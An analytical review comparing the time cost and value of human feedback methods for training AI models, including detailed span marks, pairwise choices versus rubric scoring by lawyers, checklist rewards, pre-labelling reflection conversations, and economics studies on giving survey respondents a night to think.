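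CH-Wang and colleagues say they have not yet tried a version without human feedback. As a control, Llama could revise the same answers in the same number of steps without seeing any marks, and the researchers could train another model on the result. If that model reached an Elo rating of 1580, for example, rewriting alone would account for 115 points of the 169-point lead, and the annotators' marks for the other 54, equivalent to a 58% win rate. If it reached only 1465, the marks would account for the whole lead. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) shows that such a control is feasible, since it uses a single language model both to revise answers and to check whether each revision is an improvement.

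A second control could have Llama revise randomly chosen passages, without reasons. If this worked as well as the real marks, the benefit would come from revising in small steps. If it worked worse, the difference would measure the annotators' contribution. Neither control would take more of the annotators' time, although people would still have to judge the new models' answers.

### Six minutes per question for both methods

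An earlier study, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), matched annotator time more closely and found a smaller advantage. Workers marked irrelevant or false passages in answers to factual questions, noted missing information and wrote a corrected version. For comparison, the same group of workers gave preference labels by ranking answers. The two tasks took the same time, about 6 minutes per question, and paid the same, $1.65 on average.

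The two methods took equal time per question but covered different amounts of text. Workers marked passages in one answer per question, while in the preference task they compared all six pairs among four answers, spending about one minute on each comparison. Each method took roughly 285 hours over the 2,853 training questions. The preference labels yielded 14,981 usable pairs after the researchers dropped ties.

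Wu and colleagues trained three reward models on the detailed feedback, one for each type of error, and a single reward model on the preferences. People then compared the resulting language models on 200 questions. They preferred the model trained on detailed feedback 30.5% of the time and the one trained on preferences 24.5% of the time, and saw no difference in the remaining 45%. Counting ties as half a win, the model trained on detailed feedback had a win rate of only 53%. A gap this large would arise by chance about 30% of the time if the models were equally good.

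The advantage was clearer on specific errors. The model trained on detailed feedback gave more complete information in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, and made fewer factual errors. But its annotators had marked these same types of error, so the test suited its training. The study supports using detailed feedback to correct known faults, but it is weak evidence that such feedback improves answers overall.

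More human effort did not guarantee a better model. One model was trained on 3,853 written answers, which took about 963 hours to write at roughly 15 minutes each. The model trained on detailed feedback used 1,000 written answers and the marks, which took about 535 hours in total, and its answers were more factual and complete than the first model's.

### When overall ratings did better

*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite for text-to-image models. Nine people rated their satisfaction with each of about 5,000 images on a scale from 1 to 4, and the average served as the overall label. Each image was rated on its own, so the study did not train on preference labels.

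One reward model learned to predict the overall rating directly. The others first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or showed the objects in the prompt, and then combined them into an overall score. Collins and colleagues found that the direct model was better at distinguishing good images from bad ones, both with the same number of images and with the same estimated budget.

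The budget assumed that labelling one attribute takes as much effort as giving an overall rating. On that assumption, 1,200 labels would cover 1,200 images with overall ratings, or 100 images with 12 attributes each. But two automated systems, not people, labelled the attributes for training, so the annotator effort was hypothetical.

Collins and colleagues timed people on a related task, comparing two images either overall or on one attribute. An overall choice took 52.7 seconds on average. Most attributes took between 13 and 24 seconds, while distortion took 56. All eight image-quality attributes together took 186 seconds, about 3.5 times as long as one overall choice. Assuming that each attribute judgment takes as much effort as an overall choice would make the ratio eight, which overstates the effort of giving detailed feedback.

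The direct model also won with the same number of images, so correcting the price would not reverse the result. The other models may have done worse because the automated labels differed from what people would have said, or because the 12 attributes left out things that affected people's satisfaction. The direct model could learn from anything in the image that predicted the rating, while the others could use only the attributes.

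The direct model's advantage also disappeared in a test on newly generated images. For 194 pairs on which the two kinds of reward model disagreed, people favored the direct model's choice in 25.6% of votes and the other model's choice in 24.9%, and were unsure in the remaining 49.5%. Questions about attributes often yielded no preference. People were unsure which image was more disturbing in 83% of votes and which was funnier in almost 99%.

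A second experiment tested whether choosing the right attributes would help. Collins and colleagues invented a rule for classing images as good or bad, based on whether they were photorealistic, visually compelling or chaotic. Reward models trained on those three attributes beat the direct model. Adding irrelevant attributes brought little benefit, and models given only irrelevant ones did much worse. Detailed feedback can therefore help a learner considerably, but only if the questions cover what people care about.

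### Reading time as a shared cost

Separating reading time from answering time helps reconcile the two sets of results. Someone choosing between two long responses has to read the question, part of the document and both responses. Marking passages requires the same reading, so it adds only the time for the marks. Zaidan and colleagues found direct evidence that combining tasks saves time, as all four of their annotators were faster when they classified a review and highlighted passages together than when they did the two tasks separately.

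If a simple judgment takes J seconds and each of k extra details takes m seconds, adding the details multiplies the total time by 1 + km/J. Ten marks at 8 seconds each add 80 seconds. For a judgment that takes 419 seconds, this is a 19% increase, and an annotator could complete only a fifth of another judgment in that time. For a judgment that takes 30 seconds, the annotator could complete almost three more, so the marks would have to be far more informative to be worth collecting.

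| Material | Simple judgment | Extra detail | Total time relative to simple judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long answers (CH-Wang and colleagues) | 419 seconds | About 10 marked passages, with reasons | 1.09 times |
| One film review (Zaidan and colleagues) | 28–104 seconds | 5–11 marked passages | 1.6–4.5 times |
| Two images (Collins and colleagues) | 53 seconds | 8 attributes | 4.5 times |

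The figure for images is probably higher than it would be with a well-designed interface. Workers judged each attribute in a separate task, so they had to look at the images again each time. Asking several questions after one viewing would save time, as it did when people labelled videos of robots.

Even on short texts, the time an extra question adds depends on the question. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of marking errors in machine translations. Annotators who rated how serious each error was and also assigned it to a category took a median of 38 seconds per paragraph. A different group, who rated only how serious the errors were and then scored the translation, took a median of 29 seconds. In the simulated driving study, saying whether safety was the reason for a choice took less than a second.

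Marking passages also avoids some of the waste that Collins and colleagues found. Their workers had to consider every attribute for every pair of images, including whether either image was funny. CH-Wang and colleagues let annotators mark only what they noticed and pick reasons from a list based on earlier comments. Annotators could quickly skim past irrelevant reasons and choose the ones that matched their own reactions.

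Marking passages could even be faster than choosing the better response, since it requires reading only one response instead of at least two. CH-Wang and colleagues had annotators read two responses, partly to make sure they read carefully, and suggest testing a version with only one. If its marks were just as useful, each session would probably take less than the 419 seconds needed for a plain choice. The time saved would be greatest for long texts, such as the legal documents that lawyers score against rubrics.

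## Lawyers using rubrics and lawyers choosing between two documents

In a trial by Yang and colleagues, practising lawyers assessed documents written by an AI model, either by scoring each one against a rubric or by choosing the better of two. Scoring, the structured method, took about two and a half times as long as choosing and was much worse at separating better documents from weaker ones. Extra effort can't explain this result, because the method that took more effort did worse. The length of the documents may explain a good part of it.

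### Three versions of the same legal work

The 30 tasks come from BigLaw Bench, a private collection belonging to Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers. One task is to write a checklist for closing a share purchase, and another is to write counter-arguments to a brief. Each task has a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria that legal experts wrote in advance. A document earns points for the required content, structure and style, and loses points for faults such as invented facts.

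Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, wrote the documents. The researchers prompted it to make each one excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities at once, including completeness, precision and depth of analysis. This gave them an intended quality ranking that depended on neither method.

The 51 lawyers had a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one document from each level and either scored all three or chose between the two in each possible pair. The method alternated from task to task, so the same lawyers used both, though never on the same task. They could skip tasks outside their field but couldn't skip a method.

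| | Choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments collected | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |
| Win rate: pairs in which the higher level came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Tasks with good above intermediate, after pooling | 28 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Tasks with excellent above good, after pooling | 25 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
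| Tasks with excellent above intermediate, after pooling | 29 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

### Why the two measures look so different

On the win rate, choices lead rubrics by 12.7 percentage points (interval 6.7 to 18.6). On rank correlation, choices look almost perfect and rubrics almost useless. The two measures differ because the win rate is calculated from individual judgments, whereas rank correlation is calculated after pooling all the judgments on a task, using average scores for rubrics and the Bradley–Terry model for choices.

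About 17 lawyers judged each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer is right 66.9% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority will be right about 93% of the time. The pooled choices got 82 of the 90 orderings right (91%), which is very close to that prediction. If each lawyer is right only 54.2% of the time, as with the rubrics, a majority will be right about 64% of the time. The pooled rubric scores got 51 of 90 right (57%), and Yang and colleagues could not distinguish the scores' accuracy from chance on any of the three pairs of levels.

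The lawyers' errors seem to have been close to independent. Two lawyers who compared the same two levels on a task agreed about which was better 55.3% of the time. Judges who are each right 66.9% of the time and err independently would agree 55.7% of the time.

The scale of the rank correlation widens the gap further. With only three levels, the correct order scores 1, and swapping two neighbouring levels lowers the score to 0.5. A random order scores 0 on average.

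The pooled result is the better guide for someone who plans to ask many lawyers about each task, but the win rate is more useful for someone who will ask only one, whose choice will be wrong about a third of the time. Pooling also doesn't correct a biased method. If a rubric rewards the wrong things, adding lawyers only makes the estimate of the wrong ranking more precise.

### What equal time would change

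A lawyer can make about 2.5 choices between two documents in the time it takes to give one rubric score. If lawyers had spent as much time choosing as scoring, each pair of levels would have had about 42 choices instead of 17, and the majority would have been right about 99% of the time. Equal time would therefore have increased the lead of choosing over scoring.

The figure of 2.5 somewhat overstates how many choices a lawyer could make in the time one rubric score takes, because each document appeared in two of a lawyer's three choices and was already familiar the second time. If reading took up all the time, choosing between two unfamiliar documents would take 3.84 minutes, and one rubric score would take as long as only 1.2 choices. Ordering a pair by rubric requires two scores, or about 9.5 minutes, so choosing would still take less than half as long.

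The saving also depends on how many documents are being ranked. Comparing every pair among six documents takes 15 choices and about 29 minutes, roughly as long as scoring all six. With 20 documents, comparing every pair would take six hours and scoring them about an hour and a half. But the Bradley–Terry model can also rank documents from a sample of the pairs. In the time it takes to score 20 documents, a lawyer could make about 49 choices, so each document would appear in about five of them.

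Yang and colleagues also split the judgments by how long they took. Among those faster than the median, choices had a win rate of 64.9% and rubrics 53.7%. Among slower ones, choices had 70.8% and rubrics 54.4%. Slower choices were better than faster ones, but slower rubrics were hardly better, so there is little sign that the rubrics did badly because lawyers rushed. The rank correlation suggests otherwise, since it was 0.001 for faster rubrics and 0.233 for slower ones, but barely differed for choices (0.703 and 0.720). However, each half contains only about eight or nine lawyers per task and method, and swapping one pair in a ranking changes a task's correlation by 0.5, so the win rate is probably more reliable. Nobody assigned the lawyers to work quickly or slowly, and the slower ones may simply have been more careful.

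### How much of the lead comes from length

The better documents were almost always longer. Always picking the longer one would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of pairs. The lawyers matched it in only 66.9%, so they clearly did not do this. But they chose quickly. In half of the pairs, one document was at least about 600 words longer, and most people would need over two minutes to read the extra words alone. The lawyers must have skimmed, and length is easy to notice when skimming.

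A follow-up tested this with 12 of the original lawyers and 300 pairs they had already judged. Claude rewrote the weaker document in each pair to be longer than the excellent one, which stayed the same. Lawyers preferred the excellent document 70.3% of the time before the change and 43.7% afterwards, so on average they now favoured the weaker document.

To estimate the role of length, Yang and colleagues assume that being longer helps the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. If L is the contribution of length and Q the contribution of everything else, then

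0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L

0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = 0.133, and adding them gives Q = 0.070. Length therefore accounts for 13.3 of the 20.3 points by which the original preference exceeded chance, or about 66%. This estimate is rough, as the interval for the remaining share runs from 6% to 57%.

For documents of equal length, the same model gives a win rate of 57.0%, not far above the 54.2% for rubrics. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the follow-up left out pairs of good and intermediate documents, and nobody tested how rubric scores respond to length. A longer document has more chances to satisfy a criterion, so the rubrics' small lead over chance may depend on length too. At 57.0%, pooling the choices of 17 lawyers by majority vote would give the right answer about 72% of the time instead of 93%.

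Length may also be a legitimate reason to prefer a document, since a longer memo can cover exceptions that a shorter one leaves out. The rewritten documents may have become better as well as longer, so the 66% is not an estimate of bias. Still, it weakens the claim that choosing reveals quality much better than scoring does. The time advantage is better supported, although skimming may account for some of that too.

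### Criteria that most documents met

The rubrics separated the levels poorly mainly because the documents usually earned the same points. Across all comparisons of documents from different levels, about three-quarters of the criteria ended in a tie. On the rest, the better document scored higher only slightly more often than the weaker one. When an excellent document was compared with an intermediate one, the excellent document scored higher on 14.1% of all criteria and the intermediate one on 10.5%.

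The criteria were mostly relevant. In five rubrics that the researchers checked, 80% of the items corresponded to one of the six qualities in the prompt, usually completeness. But checking whether a memo mentions a filing deadline can't distinguish a memo that only mentions it from one that also explains what happens if the client misses it. A capable model that aims for intermediate quality will still include most of the required content.

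Eight language models did both tasks, and like the lawyers, all of them recovered the intended order better by choosing than by scoring with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 89.0% with choices and 46.5% with rubrics. Models don't get tired or bored, so this suggests the problem is in the rubrics themselves, though a model that favours long answers would also do well at choosing. For GPT-5.4, penalties were part of the problem. Better documents earned more points but also lost more, and removing the penalties raised the share of tasks in which the excellent document scored above the intermediate one from 37% to 83%. Removing them made little difference for the lawyers.

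The intended order is also open to question. A practising lawyer with more than 30 years' experience judged the prompted differences realistic, and GPT-5.4 picked the better of two neighbouring levels in 69 and 67 of 100 trials. But lawyers with at least 20 years of practice matched the order in only 55.7% of their choices, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. Either the senior lawyers paid less attention or they disagreed with the prompt about what makes a document good, in which case a low win rate would not mean poor judgment.

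### Using someone else's criteria

The trial is good evidence that, when documents differ more in depth than in content, choosing between them takes less time than scoring them with a fixed rubric and recovers their order at least as well. It is much weaker evidence about methods that ask people for their own criteria, because the lawyers did not write the rubrics, could not change them, and may have disagreed with them. In the terms used for the earlier studies, the legal experts who wrote the rubrics did the value elicitation, and the lawyers who scored the documents applied the result.

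The target also differed. Li and colleagues, like Blair and colleagues, tested whether a model could predict a person's own later judgments, whereas the target here was an order that a prompt had created. If a lawyer who cares most about brevity said so in an interview, a model that learned this preference would predict that lawyer's choices well but get the intended order wrong.

A closer test of elicitation would give each lawyer about 14 minutes, the time it takes to give three rubric scores, to describe what they look for in such documents. A language model would then predict the lawyer's choices between new documents, once from the description and once from seven earlier choices, which also take about 14 minutes.

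### The time it takes to write a rubric

The median of 4.73 minutes covers only the use of a finished rubric. Someone first had to write the 393 criteria for the 30 tasks. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how long this can take. Its benchmark for AI research assistants took more than 2,800 hours of human work and contains 2,593 criteria for 101 prompts, or about 65 minutes per criterion. One expert drafted each prompt and rubric, a second sent back comments until both were satisfied, and a third did a final review.

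The 65 minutes also include writing the prompts, so they overstate the time needed for the criteria alone. Even at a quarter of that time each, 393 criteria would take about 106 hours. At the median time, 1,539 rubric scores take 121 hours, and 1,530 choices take 49. Including the time spent writing criteria could therefore nearly double the total for rubrics, which already took longer than choices.

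However, a rubric has to be written only once. *RubriX* (2026) reports about 20,000 separate checks behind the lawyers' scores, or 13 per document, and a language model can perform such checks on any number of new documents. The paper presents a fast model for this purpose. A company that trains a model on thousands of answers to the same question can spread the effort of writing the rubric over all of them. If every question needs its own rubric and has few answers, writing the rubrics takes most of the effort.

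Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, avoid this work by collecting people's choices between reports and training a model to write the criteria. At least three experts compared the two reports in each of 5,651 pairs. On new pairs, the generated criteria favoured the report that people preferred 65.7% of the time. General criteria that people had defined in advance did so 48.8% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Two experts agreed with each other 71.4% of the time, so the generated criteria came fairly close to what is achievable. But the people in this study gave only preference labels and did not put their reasons into words.

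### Rubrics and checklists as training rewards

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report that rubrics or checklists beat reward models trained on preferences. People wrote hardly any of these rubrics, so these findings don't necessarily contradict the result with the lawyers. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), for example, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria per question from a reference answer to avoid costly human annotation.

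*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes one of the clearest comparisons. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large open-weight model, wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 user instructions. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, the checklist items were whether the text is in Spanish and whether the translation is accurate and complete. The same model then graded pairs of responses on every item, and small programs helped with items that code could check exactly. The response with the higher weighted score won the pair, and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was trained on these pairs with DPO. For comparison, two existing reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, picked the winners.

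| Test | Before training | Checklists | Skywork | ArmoRM | Large model without checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InFoBench (requirements met) | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 |
| FollowBench (all requirements met) | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 |
| Arena-Hard (win rate) | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 |
| AlpacaEval (win rate) | 33.5 | 36.2 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 28.8 |

Checklists did best on the first two tests, which measure whether a response meets a list of explicit requirements and so suit a model trained on checklists. Skywork did better on the other two, which use more general requests, and its lead on AlpacaEval was wide. The reward models also predicted more accurately which response was preferred in an existing collection of pairs. On the harder chat questions in that collection, Skywork was right 89.9% of the time and the checklists 80.7%.

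No person wrote or graded a checklist, while the reward models learned from existing preference data and so relied on whatever human labelling went into it. Human effort therefore can't explain the checklists' gains, but the large model's work might. When the same large model graded responses without a checklist (last column), the results were worse on all four tests. This comparison is still unequal, because the model produced 25 scores for each checklist item but only 25 for a whole response without one. Cutting the scores per item to as few as three made little difference on InFoBench, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent. The checklist format therefore probably helps, at least with explicit requirements.

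Other results suggest that a language model can write useful criteria from very few human choices. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) derived criteria from 70 preference pairs, which a person could label in little over an hour at a minute each. With these criteria, the model Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% on RewardBench2, a test of reward models, compared with 78.2% for a reward model of the same size trained on 26 million pairs. But Qwen3-8B scored 74.4% without any criteria, so most of its accuracy came from what it already knew. Criteria derived from GPT-4's ratings instead of human choices did almost as well (80.5%), and another reward model, trained on 40 million pairs, scored 86.5%.

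*C2* (2026) compared two reward models that started from the same preference data. The one that used rubrics scored 6.5 points higher on the RM-Bench test than the one without them. But when the model without rubrics wrote its own, its accuracy fell, so a model's own criteria aren't always good enough.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 pairs of responses, many chosen because the worse response looked more impressive. AI judges were about 27 percentage points more accurate with rubrics written by people than with rubrics written by models. Two annotators independently drafted each human rubric and a senior reviewer merged the drafts, so three people worked on every question. They could have given several preference labels in the same time, and the comparison doesn't show how much those labels would have helped.

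This large benefit from human criteria is compatible with the lawyers' poor results. These rubrics listed essential conditions, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for the elderly, that many of the worse responses failed to meet. The legal documents mostly met the same criteria as each other and differed in how well they met them, which yes-or-no checks can easily miss.

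## Getting more thought from people who still give labels

In the legal trial, lawyers who took longer over a choice were more often right, but nobody had assigned them to take longer. Few of the other comparisons so far test what happens when people think harder but still give labels. If more thought alone changes labels, some of an interview's advantage may come from making people think, and a developer could get that part of the advantage while still collecting labels.

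### A conversation before labelling

In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had 104 people each label ten short posts about immigration, religion or gender that some readers would find hateful and others would not. One post says there is nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognisable. The annotators labelled each post on a five-point scale from not harmful to clearly harmful, explained the label in at least 50 words, and rated how relevant their own identity or experience felt to the post.

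Sixty participants went through a procedure called AXLE before labelling the posts. They read a short description of a tense situation, such as a town meeting about housing for undocumented migrants. A chatbot then talked with them for up to five turns about their own relationship to the themes, basing each question on something they had said. It used their answers to write a first-person account of at least 120 words, which they could reopen while labelling. The other 44 participants labelled the posts without going through AXLE.

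| | With the conversation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm rating (1–5) | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| Posts labelled clearly harmful | 17.3% | 9.5% |
| Relevance of own experience (1–5) | 3.35 | 2.94 |
| Entropy of the labels on a post | 2.05 bits | 1.88 bits |
| Agreement between people | 0.066 | 0.111 |
| Median session | 51.4 minutes | 43.8 minutes |
| Mean time per post | 198 seconds | 210 seconds |

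Entropy measures how widely people's labels are spread. If pᵢ is the share of people who chose label i, it equals

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy of the labels is 0 when everyone picks the same label and 2.32 bits when all five labels are equally common. The agreement figure is Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. After the conversation, people's labels were harsher on average and more varied.

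The increase in variety is slightly smaller than it looks. After a conversation, 36 people labelled the immigration posts, and 20 labelled them without one. A smaller group is more likely to miss some labels by chance, which lowers its measured entropy. By a standard correction, the gap in group size accounts for about 0.02 of the 0.17-bit difference. The drop in pooled agreement also doesn't hold for every topic. Agreement fell on religion and gender, where each group had only 12 people, but rose slightly on immigration, from 0.082 to 0.096.

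Munir and colleagues count lower agreement as a success because they want labels to record real differences between readers, whereas someone who trains annotators to apply a common standard would count it as a failure. We can't tell whether the labels became more accurate, because these posts have no correct label to check against.

### What the control group leaves open

Sessions with the conversation took 7.6 minutes (17%) longer, enough time to label two more posts at the control group's pace. More labels from the control group would have made its average of 2.78 more precise, but there is no reason to think they would have raised it to 3.12. A difference in the amount of labelling is therefore a poor explanation for this result.

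A difference in thinking is harder to rule out, because the control group had no task of similar length. Any ten minutes of reflection might have made people read the posts more carefully. The opening description might have made them think of migrants or religious minorities. Participants might also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see, which psychologists call a demand effect. Only the conversation group had an introduction that mentioned lived experience. A control group that talked to the same chatbot about an unrelated subject would have helped separate these explanations.

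Munir and colleagues acknowledge that the harsher ratings could be a demand effect and offer the rise in entropy as their main evidence against it. They reason that pressure towards one answer should make people agree more. But pressure that works on only some people can make the group agree less. If ten people would all have called a post "likely not harmful", but five of them move one step up the scale to please the researchers, the entropy rises from 0 to 1 bit.

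The results by topic are more informative. On gender posts, the average harm rating barely changed (2.94 to 2.88), while entropy rose from 1.74 to 2.11 bits. Some people must have raised their ratings while others lowered theirs, which simple pressure to find harm would not explain. On religion posts, the average rose from 2.53 to 3.33 and the spread stayed about the same, as such pressure would produce.

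The written explanations show that the conversation changed how people reasoned, at least some of the time. In a sample of 240 explanations from 24 participants, 51% of those written after a conversation drew on the person's own experience, group membership or familiarity with similar rhetoric, compared with 21% in the control group. The share that appealed to the literal wording alone was 13% after a conversation and 41% in the control group. But 44% of the explanations written after a conversation had no detectable connection to the person's account, and 30% of these drew on personal knowledge, which is not clearly different from the control group. Two of the 12 sampled participants who had the conversation ended all ten of their explanations with the same sentence, which looks more like compliance than reflection.

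The chatbot may also have added ideas. Five of the 12 accounts the researchers checked contained something the conversation did not support, such as a stronger emotion than the person had expressed. The same concern applies to the values cards in the moral graph trial.

### When a fixed cost pays for itself

A conversation before labelling takes the same time whether the person then labels ten posts or a thousand. The median time spent on everything except labelling was 18.6 minutes with the conversation and 7.9 minutes without it, a difference of 10.7 minutes. That difference adds about 64 seconds per label if the person labels ten posts, and about six seconds if they label 100.

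Munir and colleagues also consider whether the conversation could save time overall, because people labelled slightly faster after it. If the conversation takes F extra seconds and then saves s seconds per post, the two procedures take equally long after F/s posts. The researchers project that this happens at about 48 posts, which implies a saving of 13 seconds per post. They call the projection illustrative because the difference in labelling speed was not statistically significant and the calculation ignores fatigue.

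The projection is very sensitive to the time saved. Munir and colleagues recruited half of the participants because they had direct experience of the topic, such as having migrated, and half because they had none. The last column of the table shows 642 seconds, the fixed time assumed for both groups, divided by the time saved in each.

| Participants | Time per post without the conversation | Time per post with it | Saving | Break-even |
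|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 209.9 seconds | 197.7 seconds | 12.2 seconds | 53 posts |
| With direct experience | 224.6 seconds | 201.7 seconds | 22.9 seconds | 28 posts |
| Without direct experience | 195.2 seconds | 193.7 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 428 posts |

For people without direct experience, the conversation would rarely save as much time as it takes. But it changed their labels more, raising their harm ratings by 0.40 points, compared with 0.28 for people with direct experience.

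Participants also labelled only ten posts, and labelling 48 at this pace would take nearly three hours. The effect of the conversation could wear off well before then, since many explanations within the first ten posts already showed no sign of it. Munir and colleagues suggest that platforms could run the conversation once per worker and topic, then show the account again during later tasks. Each conversation would then serve hundreds of labels, but nobody has tested whether an old account still affects how people read.

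A developer who wants the different labels anyway doesn't need the conversation to save time. It only has to be worth the extra time it adds per label, which becomes small after a few dozen posts.

### Explaining a judgment after making it

AXLE asks people to reflect before they label, so the reflection can change their labels. He and colleagues had people compare chatbot replies, then collected explanations and left the labels unchanged.

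Their 32 annotators judged which reply was more helpful or more harmless, or said they had no preference. Each annotator judged 100 pairs per task, and ten did both tasks. The annotators then watched a replay of their own session and explained aloud how they had understood the conversation, compared the replies and reached a decision. Next, a language model read one to eight of a person's judgments, with or without the explanations, and predicted that person's judgments on 60 other pairs.

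The following figures are averages over four language models and over one, two, four and eight examples, a mean of 3.75 examples. The rows on time and gain per minute use the published times multiplied by 3.75.

| | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time per judgment | 56 seconds | 57 seconds |
| Mean extra time per spoken explanation | 309 seconds | 275 seconds |
| Accuracy with no examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
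| Accuracy with judgments only | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Accuracy with judgments and explanations | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Time for the judgments | 3.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Extra time for the explanations | 19.3 minutes | 17.2 minutes |
| Points gained per minute of judging | 1.05 | 0.13 |
| Points gained per extra minute of explaining | 0.08 | 0.21 |

Explanations were the most useful addition on both tasks, but they made each example take about six times as long. On harmlessness, a minute of judging raised accuracy more than ten times as much as a minute of explaining, and the gain from explanations was not statistically significant. On helpfulness, explaining did better per minute, mainly because the judgments alone added so little.

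These rates are rough. The system first predicts whether the person has a preference and then which reply they prefer, drawing separate examples for each step. If the two sets never overlapped, people would have had to supply twice as many examples, which would halve every rate in the table but leave the ratio between judging and explaining the same.

The benefit of extra examples also runs out quickly, which the averages don't show. Going from one example to four raised accuracy by 5.6 points on harmlessness and 2.8 on helpfulness, but going from four to eight added only 0.3 points on harmlessness and nothing on helpfulness. Each person could have given another 18 to 21 judgments in the 17 to 19 minutes that the explanations took, but these models might have learned little from them. So once a person has given a few labels, explanations could be a better use of that time than more labels.

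That conclusion might be reversed with a learner that makes better use of labels, like the small network in the kidney-allocation study. He and colleagues never tried more than eight examples or a learner trained specifically on each person's labels.

A simple rule that always guesses a person's most frequent answer would be right about 50% of the time on harmlessness and 47% on helpfulness. The version of their system with explanations beats this by less than a point on harmlessness and by about seven points on helpfulness. The rule needs no explanations, but it needs enough labels to show which answer the person gives most often.

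In the best single result, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 58.1% on harmlessness with eight explained judgments, compared with 48.2% with no examples. Collecting those eight examples takes about 49 minutes, enough for 52 plain judgments. He and colleagues tested 64 combinations of model, type of example and number of examples, so the best result is probably partly luck. After they corrected for the number of tests, only three combinations on harmlessness and none on helpfulness were significantly better than the same model without examples.

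They also recorded every click, scroll and pause while people judged the replies. This took no extra time, but adding the recordings to the judgments lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on harmlessness and 0.9 on helpfulness, so more information about a person doesn't always help. The explanations probably helped because they stated the person's reasons in a form a language model can use.

### A night to think about the answer

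Neither study changed only the time people had to think. Economists have come closer, partly out of concern that quick survey answers may not reflect settled preferences. In contingent valuation surveys, researchers ask people what they would pay for something that isn't sold in a market, often a public good such as cleaner air. In some of these surveys, researchers ask every group the same question but give one group a night to think before answering.

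In *The economic value of improved air quality in urban Africa*, Donfouet, Cook and Jeanty (2014) interviewed 496 heads of household in Douala, Cameroon. They described a programme that would reduce illness from air pollution by 25% and asked whether people would vote for it if it added a certain amount to one electricity bill. The amount varied from 200 to 1,000 CFA francs (about $0.37 to $1.87). One group answered as soon as they heard the amount, and another answered the next day.

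At 200 francs, 51% of the first group said yes, compared with 35% of the second group, which had a night to think. The night to think reduced the average amount people were willing to pay by 13% to 24%, depending on how it was calculated. People in the second group said they had spent an average of 30 minutes thinking about the question, and 73% had discussed it with someone.

The researchers assigned whole city blocks to each group, and the groups differed. For instance, 43% of those who waited had been to university, compared with 25% of those who answered at once. This is unlikely to explain the result, since university-educated people were generally more willing to pay. But with only 18 blocks across three groups, other differences between neighbourhoods may have contributed to it.

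Time to think mattered only when people had it before answering. Interviewers returned the next day to the 169 people who had answered at once and invited them to reconsider. Only three changed their answer, all from no to yes. Donfouet and colleagues suggest that people had anchored on their first answer or felt that the task was finished. Annotators asked to check their labels after a break may therefore rarely change them, even if they would have answered differently with more time at the start.

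### More consistent choices

A study of vaccines in Hue, Vietnam, is closer to preference labelling, because people chose between options several times. In *Reliability of Stated Preferences for Cholera and Typhoid Vaccines*, Cook, Whittington and colleagues (2007) gave 400 people six cards each. Every card offered a cholera vaccine, a typhoid vaccine or neither, and the vaccines differed in price, effectiveness and how long they lasted. Half of the participants chose during the interview. The other half kept the cards overnight and reported spending an average of 37 minutes on them, about six minutes per card.

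People with more time declined both vaccines more often in 16 of the 18 choices the researchers designed, and they were willing to pay about half as much. For a cholera vaccine that is 99% effective for three years, their median willingness to pay was $5.89, compared with $13.30 for people with less time.

People who had a night to think also made somewhat more consistent choices. Of the 200 people who answered at once, 22 contradicted themselves, for example by preferring a vaccine to nothing on one card and nothing to the same vaccine on another. Of the 200 who had a night, 14 contradicted themselves. The difference is borderline significant, and it shrank to 18 against 14 after the first group had a chance to revise its answers overnight.

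The two groups had almost equal numbers of people whose consistency the researchers couldn't test because they always made the same choice and so couldn't contradict themselves. More of those who had a night to think always chose neither vaccine (56 people against 37), but fewer always chose the same type of vaccine. However, people who took the cards home could lay all six side by side, so some of the gain in consistency may come from seeing the choices together. An annotation interface could show them together without the overnight wait.

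### Whether it was the thinking that mattered

Cook, Jeuland and colleagues (2011), in *Giving stated preference respondents “time to think”*, combined the Hue results with similar vaccine studies from India, Bangladesh and Mozambique. Across the four countries, a night to think reduced what people would pay for their own vaccine by about 40% on average, although some of the individual differences were not significant. It also made some people more certain of their answers. In Kolkata, 86% of those asked about a cholera vaccine after a night said they were very certain, compared with 68% of those who answered at once. There was no such difference for a typhoid vaccine.

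Besides more time, a night gives people the chance to talk to their families, as 69% did with their spouse in these studies, and to decide without an interviewer waiting for an answer. Conversation doesn't seem to explain the lower amounts. When the researchers left out everyone who had waited and discussed the decision, the effect remained and was generally larger. But the remaining people who had waited had chosen not to discuss it, so they may have differed from the others in other ways.

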